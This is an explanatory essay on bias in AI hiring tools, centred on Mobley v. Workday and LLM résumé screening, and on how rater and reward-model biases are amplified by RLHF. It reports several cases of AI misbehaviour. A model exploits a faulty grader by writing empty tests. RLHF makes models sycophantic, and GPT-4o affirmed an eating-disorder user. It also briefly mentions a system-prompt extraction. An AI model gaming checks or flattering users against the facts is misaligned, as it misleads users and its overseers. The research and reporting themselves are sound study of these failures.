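Most hiring lawsuits are against one employer, but *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California, is against a company whose software thousands of employers use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours.

Mobley and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday disputes this and says that its tools consider only qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject. One of its features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and rates the match as "strong", "good",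 "fair" or "low".

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim against Workday as a group. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats the use of Workday's recommendation system as one policy that applied to all of them. Lin reasoned that they share the question of whether the system disadvantages older applicants, however much weight each employer gave to its recommendations. At that stage the plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations, and she did not find that the system discriminates. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). That figure does not show how many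 of those applications an AI feature had scored.

Workday lost several further rulings in 2026. Early in the year, Lin held that the federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees (HR Dive), though she dismissed some other claims. In June she let most of the amended case proceed, including a claim that the software can weed people out for "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in their employment history (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She then refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

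The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue together. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of people allegedly disadvantaged by race, sex, age or disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features on different data, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on and how to set them up. Workday also says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that any of these features assessed them. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

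In effect, the two sides disagree about whether Workday's customers share one encoded judgment or use thousands of separate ones. Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If the features caused the rejections, one would expect some difference between the two groups. But the declarations come from people who chose to join a lawsuit, and the comparison does not account for differences between the jobs. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data handed over in the case did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

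A long run of rejections cannot establish the software's effect either. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance independently, about 370 of every million people who applied 100 times would get no offers by luck alone. Many more would get none once differences in their qualifications and in the jobs they wanted are taken into account. To establish that effect, someone would have to compare similar applicants whom the software did and did not score.

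### Language models that read résumés

Employers can now use a general-purpose language model to compare a résumé with a job advert without giving it examples of their own staff. This removes one way for an employer's judgment to get into the tool, but the model's training introduces other preferences.

Researchers usually look for these errors with counterfactual pairs, which are résumés that differ only in the name. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had several leading models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned details. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. At a given cutoff, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. The effect on one application is small, but its direction is the same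 each time.

The size of such effects depends heavily on the setting. In the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, an instruction to avoid bias removed the racial gap in approvals. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that similar instructions stopped working in hiring when the prompt included realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, and every model they tested favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. An and colleagues, by contrast, found a bias against Black men. An employer therefore cannot assume that test results from one prompt will hold for the prompt it uses.

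Some preferences are unrelated to race or sex. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models tend to prefer résumés they wrote over those written by people or other models, even when the content is of similar quality. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Few human recruiters would favour applicants this strongly for writing like them. If one model became the standard screener, its preference would affect applicants everywhere.

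Choosing a different supplier may give less protection than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This matches what Hossain and colleagues found with AI judges. The models in all these experiments date from 2025 or earlier and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the exact figures are out of date. But greater accuracy alone is no reason to expect the newer models to make more independent errors.

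Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this guards against a biased AI by asking 528 people to choose between equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one race, they chose the favoured candidates in up to 90% of cases. Some were swayed even when they thought the advice was poor. The participants had no stake in whom they chose, and a recruiter who must work with the new employee might look more carefully, although one with 2,404 applications to get through may not have time.

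## Do many raters cancel out one rater's quirks?

Language models like the ones that now read résumés get some of their preferences from raters. A reward model may learn from thousands of raters, which can cancel out one person's odd tastes, as happened with officer 17's when the bank trained its model on all hundred officers. How much those tastes cancel out depends on how the developer divides the work among raters, and tastes that most raters share do not cancel out at all.

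### Whose judgment does a reward model hold?

A rating is a quirk only relative to some standard, and developers do not always say which standard they mean. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to review. They may provide evidence about something else, such as whether an answer is true or whether the public would find it offensive. Or, if they are a representative sample of the public, they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave.

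Suppose a rater marks down an answer because it contains a mild swear word. If the designers don't mind swearing and want raters to judge as they would, the rater has made a mistake. If the designers want to know what the public finds offensive, the rating is evidence, and it may be right even if it surprises them. If the raters have the authority to decide, the rating is a vote, and it isn't wrong just because other raters outnumber it.

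OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early RLHF project, used raters to extend its researchers' judgment. About 40 contractors produced the data, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Coyne quotes the researchers as saying "we are aligning to our preferences" and notes that they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic, by contrast, mostly let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That is a poor result if the workers were standing in for the researchers, but not necessarily if they were supplying independent evidence.

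Coyne finds that many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI, for example, asked its raters to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying by whose standards. Some raters will then guess what the company wants while others give their own opinion, and the preference data will mix the two.

### The common part and the personal part

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) works out which rater biases a model can learn. It studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward models, so the reasoning also applies to them.

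Suppose five raters all like bullet points. Each of them chooses as if bullet points added something to an answer's score: 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.4. The average, 1.2, is the common part of their bias. The personal part is whatever is left over for each rater: −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0 and +1.2. The choices of rater *k* then follow this formula:

P(*k* prefers A to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B + (*c* + *p*_k) × (*d*_A − *d*_B))

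Here *r* is an answer's real quality, *c* is the common part, *p*_k is the rater's personal part, and *d* is 1 for an answer with bullet points and 0 for one without. If both answers have bullet points, or neither does, the last term is zero, so the bias makes no difference.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that a trained model can absorb the common part but not the personal part. The common part depends only on the answer, so the model can add 1.2 to the score of every answer with bullet points. To absorb the personal part too, it would have to add another 1.2 when the fifth rater is choosing and subtract 0.6 when the first one is. But the model's only inputs are the prompt and the answer, so it has to give the same score whoever is choosing. One number could match every rater's personal part only if those parts were all equal, and because they add up to zero, they would all have to be zero.

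The proof assumes that someone has named the feature in advance and that a program can detect it in an answer. It also assumes that a rater's liking for the feature adds the same amount on every prompt, and that the model gets no information about who voted. The proof shows only what a model could learn, which may differ from what it does learn in training.

Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 raters with known biases towards the names signed under answers, then used DPO to train a small language model on their preferences. The model signed with a woman's name about half the time before training and 96% of the time afterwards. The researchers then added a term for rater bias to the training formula and left it out of the finished model, which removed 81% to 95% of the shift, depending on the model and the type of name. Giving each rater a separate term on top of the shared one barely changed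 the finished model, as the proof predicts. With real raters, who tended to favour longer answers, the correction removed only about half of the added length.

The correction works only if the developer decides what counts as bias, because developers cannot tell from the votes whether raters favour bullet points out of bias or because bullet points make answers better. Adding 1 to the quality of every answer with bullet points, and subtracting 1 from every rater's bias towards them, leaves the predicted votes unchanged. Developers can still recover the differences between raters from the votes, as long as enough raters have judged the same pairs to link the whole group together. They can therefore use preference data to detect one rater's quirk, but not to find out whether everyone is biased in the same direction.

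### When does a personal quirk survive?

Averaging across raters shrinks one rater's quirk but doesn't remove it, because the quirk is included in the average. Suppose bullet points are worth 2 points to one rater and nothing to the others. The table shows what a reward model would learn from pairs of equally good answers where only one answer in each pair has bullet points.

| Share of votes cast by this rater | How often the answer with bullet points wins | Extra score for bullet points |
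|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.4% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 53.8% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 88.1% | 2.00 |

Having a hundred raters makes one rater's quirk almost harmless if they all rate equal shares, but it offers little protection if that rater does half the work.

Some early projects relied on very few people. Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's 2022 data. If each of the 20 did 4% of the work and many others shared the rest thinly, personal quirks would average out about as well as they would among 31 equally busy raters. (The calculation squares each person's share, adds up the squares and divides 1 by the total: 1 / (20 × 0.04²) ≈ 31.)

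Newer public datasets can depend much less on a few raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one with 3,603 raters in five countries. The median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. Since at least half of the raters completed 26 or more, the busiest one completed at most about 0.5% of all the conversations. MultiPref has 227 raters and 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by four people, which averages about 184 judgments per rater. However, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) found that some of these raters had labelled very few pairs.

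A small share of volunteers can give most of the ratings. On Community Notes, where users rate notes that add context to social media posts, 20% of users give roughly 80% of the ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). Voting was more evenly spread on a site that compares AI-generated 3D models. *3D Arena* (2025) reports a median of 8 votes per person, with only 3.7% of people casting more than 50. Neither site collects ratings of chatbot answers, so these are only analogies. Figures for chatbot ratings are hard to get because many open preference datasets do not identify their raters, as Huang and colleagues point out. Ratings in companies' private data could be more or less concentrated than on either site.

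One rater may judge every question about a rare topic such as beekeeping, just as officer 17 judged every seasonal worker at the mountain branch. The topic then identifies the rater, which breaks the assumption that the model has no information about who voted. Because every rating on beekeeping shares that one rater's bias, the model can learn to favour bullet points in answers about beekeeping and nowhere else.

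A second rater for each pair would help, but some datasets don't have one. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, had only one participant per conversation. In MultiPref, two experts judged every pair and disagreed 50.1% of the time. When two raters disagree, there is no majority, so a tie-breaking rule decides about half of the experts' labels.

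### How does pooling settle disagreements?

Even raters with no unusual quirks can disagree because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single reward model trained on everyone's votes ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule scores each answer by how often raters prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

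The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to treat a mild burn, and 100 raters compare three answers. Answer A has no warning, B has a one-line warning and C has a page of warnings. Sixty raters dislike warnings and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 think a warning is essential but prefer a short one, so they rank the answers B, C, A.

| Answer | Results against the other two | Average |
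|---|---|---|
| A | preferred to B by 60%, to C by 60% | 60% |
| B | preferred to A by 40%, to C by 100% | 70% |
| C | preferred to A by 40%, to B by 0% | 20% |

A is the first choice of 60 raters and would win a vote against either of the others, but the reward model gives B the highest score. Training produces scores that predict the right total number of wins for each answer, so the answer with the most wins scores highest. If C scores 0, A scores about 1.2 and B about 1.5. Those scores imply that raters prefer B to A 58% of the time, although they prefer A 60% of the time.

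Choosing B may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But B leads A only because the options include C, which nobody ranks first. If the developer had left C out, A would have won by 60 to 40. Raters can also gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. Suppose including this information makes an answer 1 point less useful to each well-off student and 10 points more useful to each poorer student. If 80% of students are well-off, the average benefit is 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favor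 the answer without the information. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

A single odd rater therefore usually has little effect. Someone who casts 1% of the votes on every pair can change an answer's Borda count by no more than one percentage point, which matters only when two answers are almost tied. The 40 raters in the burn example had far more influence because they all shared the same preference.

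### Can working conditions bias many raters at once?

Working in the same conditions may lead raters to prefer the same kinds of answers. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that prolonged stress could change which answers people prefer. For example, someone who has spent weeks reading about violence and self-harm might start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort over those that move on to practical advice.

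They illustrate the effect with a calculation. Suppose raters normally choose the comforting answer 50% of the time, but choose it 65% of the time when under strain. If strained raters supply a fifth of the votes, the comforting answer wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65%, or 53%, of its comparisons. Hiring more people to work in the same conditions would not remove the shift, as with any shared bias.

Shared conditions could also reduce the effective number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. This makes the three-point shift harder to measure precisely, though no larger. A developer who checks whether raters agree with each other may also miss the shift, because colleagues under the same strain would tend to agree.

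Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these values for illustration. No one has directly measured the correlation among preference raters, and most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who do a different job. The idea is still plausible, because some people may do both jobs and preference raters can meet distressing prompts too. Researchers could test it by checking whether raters favor comforting answers more as they read more disturbing material, but they would need access to the companies' records of individual raters.

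### Preferences that come from no rater

Even a perfectly balanced group of raters would not fully determine a reward model's preferences, because the language model it is built on already has some. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models that anyone can download, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma family of language models.

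The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary, meaning every word or piece of a word it can process, rather than sampling a few answers. This ranks every possible one-token answer, so the method can't miss a model's favourite. They repeated the search with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

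The comparison used lists of words that psychologists had sorted by the values the words express. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about agency, or individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills". Those built on Gemma gave relatively high ranks to words about communion, or relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

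Both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, but the gap was larger in the Gemma group. It averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama group averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. In an earlier study, Christian and others compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

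The language models that the reward models were built on differed in the same way. Christian and colleagues compared how likely Llama and Gemma were to produce each word, and found the difference even in versions that had only been through the first stage of training, on general text. Some of a reward model's preferences therefore exist before anyone rates an answer.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then held steady. In further runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took about 100,000 or more.

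That result may not hold for other models. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, that developer's training method was designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's biases too.

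The experiments trained only small models and mostly measured single-word answers, although the earlier study found similar patterns in longer ones. Newer models may also have different preferences. Still, the controlled comparison is good evidence that two developers can buy the same ratings from the same people and get different reward models.

### Principles written by a small team

Constitutional AI replaces the tastes of many human raters with the judgment of whoever wrote the principles. Coyne argues that detailed principles encode more of the designers' preferences than a brief instruction such as "avoid harmfulness" given to human raters. The AI rater also affects the ratings, because it interprets the principles using what it learned in training. If Christian and colleagues' findings extend to AI raters, two such raters could apply the same principle about freedom differently.

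The best-known text of this kind is *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, and write that the document directly shapes how Claude behaves. The author list has five people, followed by "several Claude models" and many other contributors.

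The main argument for this approach is that other people can inspect the reasons for a judgment, which preference labels leave out. The constitution is 84 pages long and discusses the thinking behind its values, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. A critic can quote a sentence and explain what is wrong with it, and Anthropic can rewrite it. Nobody can do this with a preference spread across 100,000 ratings. Co-authors and outside reviewers can also object to one person's odd idea before it reaches a model.

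The main argument against it is that very few people make decisions that affect a great many others. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, objects that a team in San Francisco chose the values of a system that operates in dozens of countries. It also argues that the document is so thorough that it makes questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, add that calling the document a constitution may obscure who holds power over the AI and who is accountable for it.

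Publishing the text does little to answer these objections, because readers can criticise it but can't vote on it. Readers also can't tell from the text how a model will weigh one principle against another in a particular conversation. If an odd idea in a principle gets past the reviewers, there are no other raters to dilute it, so it can affect every comparison to which that principle applies.

Coyne describes an alternative called Collective Constitutional AI, in which a group chosen to represent the public writes the principles. This gives more people a say in the principles, but an AI system still interprets them in each case.

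## How does a quirk in the reward spread through a language model?

A quirk in a reward model affects users only after developers train a language model on its scores. That training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether or not the scores are accurate, so it can turn a habit found in one answer in a thousand into the language model's normal style.

### Why training makes a rare answer common

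The Bradley–Terry formula turns raters' choices into scores, and a second formula gives the language model's output after training on those scores. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls the penalty for moving away from the original probabilities, and the lower it is, the further the model can move. If training finds the best possible balance between score and penalty, the new probability of an answer *y* is:

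*p*_new(*y*) = *p*_old(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/τ) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of *p*_old × e^(*r*/τ) over all possible answers to the prompt. Dividing by *Z* makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The exponential comes from the penalty. Moving a tiny amount of probability from answer B to answer A changes the average score in proportion to *r*_A − *r*_B. It changes the penalty in proportion to τ times the difference between ln(*p*_new/*p*_old) for A and for B. At the best balance these two changes are equal, because otherwise a further move would help. They are equal for every pair of answers only if training has multiplied each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(*r*/τ).

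Suppose a language model ends 0.1% of its answers with a proverb, and a reward model gives those answers an undeserved bonus. If the answers are otherwise equally good, training multiplies the odds of a proverb by e^(bonus/τ).

| Bonus, in units of the temperature | Odds multiplied by | Answers that end with a proverb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 13% |
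| 7 | 1,097 | 52% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 96% |

In the last row, the odds start at about 1 to 1,000. Multiplying them by 22,026 gives about 22 answers with a proverb for every one without, or 96% of answers.

A bonus of 10 units may reflect only a moderate preference. At a temperature of 0.1, it equals 1 point of reward, which is what the reward model learns if raters choose the proverb in 73% of comparisons. Those raters chose the plain answer 27% of the time, but the trained model gives it only 4% of the time. At a temperature of 1, training would multiply the odds of a proverb by the raters' odds of preferring it, about 2.7, but at 0.1 it multiplies them by the tenth power of that number.

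Pooling many raters still helps, because training can amplify only the quirks that remain after pooling. In the earlier bullet-point example, a rater with 1% of the votes added 0.02 to the score. At a temperature of 0.1, that raises the odds of bullet points by about a fifth. A rater with half the votes added 0.80, which at the same temperature would raise a style's share of answers from 0.1% to about 75%.

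### Picking the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the language model. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. If the bonus is so large that any answer with a proverb beats any without, the user gets a proverb unless all *n* answers lack one:

share with a proverb = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

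This gives about 1% for 10 answers, 10% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Best-of-*n* can make a quirk at most *n* times as common, however large the bonus, but the training formula has no such limit.

A smaller bonus can make proverbs more common or rarer, depending on how many answers are compared. Suppose every answer with a proverb scores higher than exactly 90% of the model's answers. If the highest-scoring of *n* answers is chosen, the share with a proverb is *n* × 0.001 × 0.9^(*n*−1). Choosing from 10 answers raises that share from 0.1% to about 0.4%, but choosing from 100 almost eliminates proverbs, because an answer without one nearly always scores higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the general rule that best-of-*n* makes a trait more common if answers with the trait are over-represented among the highest scorers, with a larger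 *n* giving more weight to the very top.

### What the formula leaves out

The training formula describes an ideal result that real training only approaches. If 0.1% of answers contain a proverb, a sample of 8,000 answers will include about eight of them. A habit that occurs once in a million answers probably won't appear in the sample, so training can't reinforce it. Developers may also stop training early. And if proverbs tend to come with worse answers, the lower quality will offset some of the bonus.

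The formula also treats every prompt separately, so a bonus for proverbs in speeches would have no effect on answers about tax. In a real language model, the same weights produce both the speeches and the tax answers, so a habit learned in one setting can appear in another.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated both amplification and spread in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained a small language model on programming problems with a faulty grader, which ran a test function that the model could write itself and gave full marks if the function ran without an error. An empty test could therefore pass a wrong program. The model exploited this loophole in 0.0% of its answers before training and 49.8% after. It must have found the loophole by chance at least once before the reward could reinforce it.

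Zhao and colleagues trained the model with one system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. When they switched to a system prompt that forbade the trick, the model still used it in 53.6% of its answers.

Adding the usual penalty for moving away from the original model brought the trick back to zero, but it also seemed to prevent useful learning. The model solved 38.0% of problems before training, 45.4% after training without the penalty and 40.7% after training with it. These differences are only a rough guide, because results without the penalty varied by about six points between runs. With a penalty that applied only to answers the model gave without the training prompt, the trick appeared in no more than 0.2% of answers, and the model solved 44.2% of problems.

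### When do raters make a model more agreeable?

Raters can share several biases, including a liking for flattery. Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a bias makes a language model more *sycophantic*, by which they mean more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

For any prompt that contains a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. They prove that training increases agreement exactly when the average of e^(*r*/τ) is higher among the agreeing answers, where *r* is an answer's score and τ is the temperature. When training is gentle (high τ), the condition simplifies to the agreeing answers having a higher average score.

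The two conditions can give opposite results. Suppose a model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores 1. Nine-tenths of its corrections score 0, but the rest are excellent and score 5, so corrections average 0.5. At a temperature of 10, training raises agreement slightly, to 50.9%. At a temperature of 1, it cuts agreement to about 15%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the excellent corrections. Similarly, if a reward model prefers corrections on average, a few very persuasive, high-scoring flattering answers could still cause training to raise agreement.

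Shapira and colleagues add that a model already confident of the facts almost always corrects the user, so there is little agreement to amplify. This is reassuring only when the difference in scores is modest. In the proverb example, a large bonus made the habit dominant even though it began at 0.1%.

To connect the scores to the raters, they define a measure of bias. It uses only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. If *P* is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, the bias is:

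*B* = average of ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) over all such pairs

When raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, *B* equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting answers, so a positive *B* means gentle training makes the model more sycophantic. If the fit is imperfect, this still holds as long as *B* is large compared with the error in the fit.

Counting how often raters prefer the agreeing answer can wrongly predict how training will change the model. If they prefer it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they prefer it in 54% of comparisons overall. Yet *B* is about −0.09, because the strong preference against agreement in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preference for it in the other nine, so gentle training would make the model less agreeable.

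The researchers then tested three publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with the reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of them.

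Those scores also predicted how behaviour would change. When the researchers used best-of-*n* selection on a separate language model, sycophancy rose with *n* on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. That language model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

The reward models behind the 30–40% figure may have been responding partly to an encouraging tone, because the researchers got both sets of answers from one model, telling it to support the user for one set and to be accurate for the other. The reward models were also small, and the figure may differ for the larger, private ones that companies often use.

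Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = τ × ln(*M*_agree / *M*_correct)

Each *M* is the average of e^(*r*/τ) for that kind of answer, and the penalty is zero if *M*_agree is smaller than *M*_correct. For example, if a model agrees 20% of the time, the temperature is 0.1 and *M*_agree is four times *M*_correct, ordinary training would raise agreement to 50%. A penalty of about 0.14 points holds it at 20%. The researchers prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this penalty changes the result of training the least.

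The penalty does nothing about the original 20%. It also needs software that can recognise agreement, and training might teach the model to agree in ways the software misses. The researchers did not test their correction, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-*n* selection.

### Why did OpenAI release a flattering ChatGPT?

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The company explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

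OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

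Reweighting can have a sharp effect. In an invented example, the main signal takes 1 point from a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 2. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and the rest on the thumbs signal, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points, but with 60% on the main signal, it raises the total by 0.2. If 5% of the model's answers are flattering at the start and the temperature is 0.1, the first weighting cuts that share to 0.1% and the second raises it to 28%.

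Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be especially prone to this problem because the person who rates the answer also wrote the prompt. Someone who believes a myth may reward an answer that repeats it, while an independent rater is less likely to share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings make models more sycophantic, but they have not tested this.

Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers'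 impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was poor protection against this error because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, which the update had also added to the reward. The trial was therefore partly testing whether the model had learned what it was trained to do. The bank had the same problem when it tested a model of the fifth loan officer against her own past decisions.

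OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Two days later it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. VentureBeat (2025) dates that statement to 29 April.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt as an emergency fix, so a difference between the two versions doesn't show that the earlier wording caused the flattery.

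Some of the flattery was merely irritating, but OpenAI said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about mental health. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. Nobody has published a count of people who came to harm. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, even a rare response of this kind could have reached many people who really had such a disorder.

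### How did goblins get into ChatGPT?

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a much sillier habit to a reward intended for one optional personality.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

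Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later, so staff examined where they appeared. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. If the model had picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across responses.

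The playful prompt explained part of the pattern, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning. For the same task, they compared how each reward signal had scored answers with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The answers could also differ in other ways, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of those words, but the consistency suggested that this signal was a cause.

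OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit had spread, staff tracked how often the model used creature words with and without the prompt during training. Use of these words rose by almost the same proportion in both cases. If the word "goblin" became five times as common in Nerdy answers, for example, it also became about five times as common elsewhere, from a much lower starting point.

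Developers often use a model's answers as examples for further training, and this next step made the habit harder to remove. Staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

Reusing answers in this way lets small bonuses add up. In the proverb example, a bonus of 2 temperature units raises the rate of proverbs from 0.1% to 0.7%. If the next model learns that new rate from the old model's answers and then trains on the same reward, the rate reaches about 5%. Two more rounds raise it to 29% and then 75%, the same result as a single bonus of 8 units. Each round might look harmless to someone who compared a model only with its predecessor.

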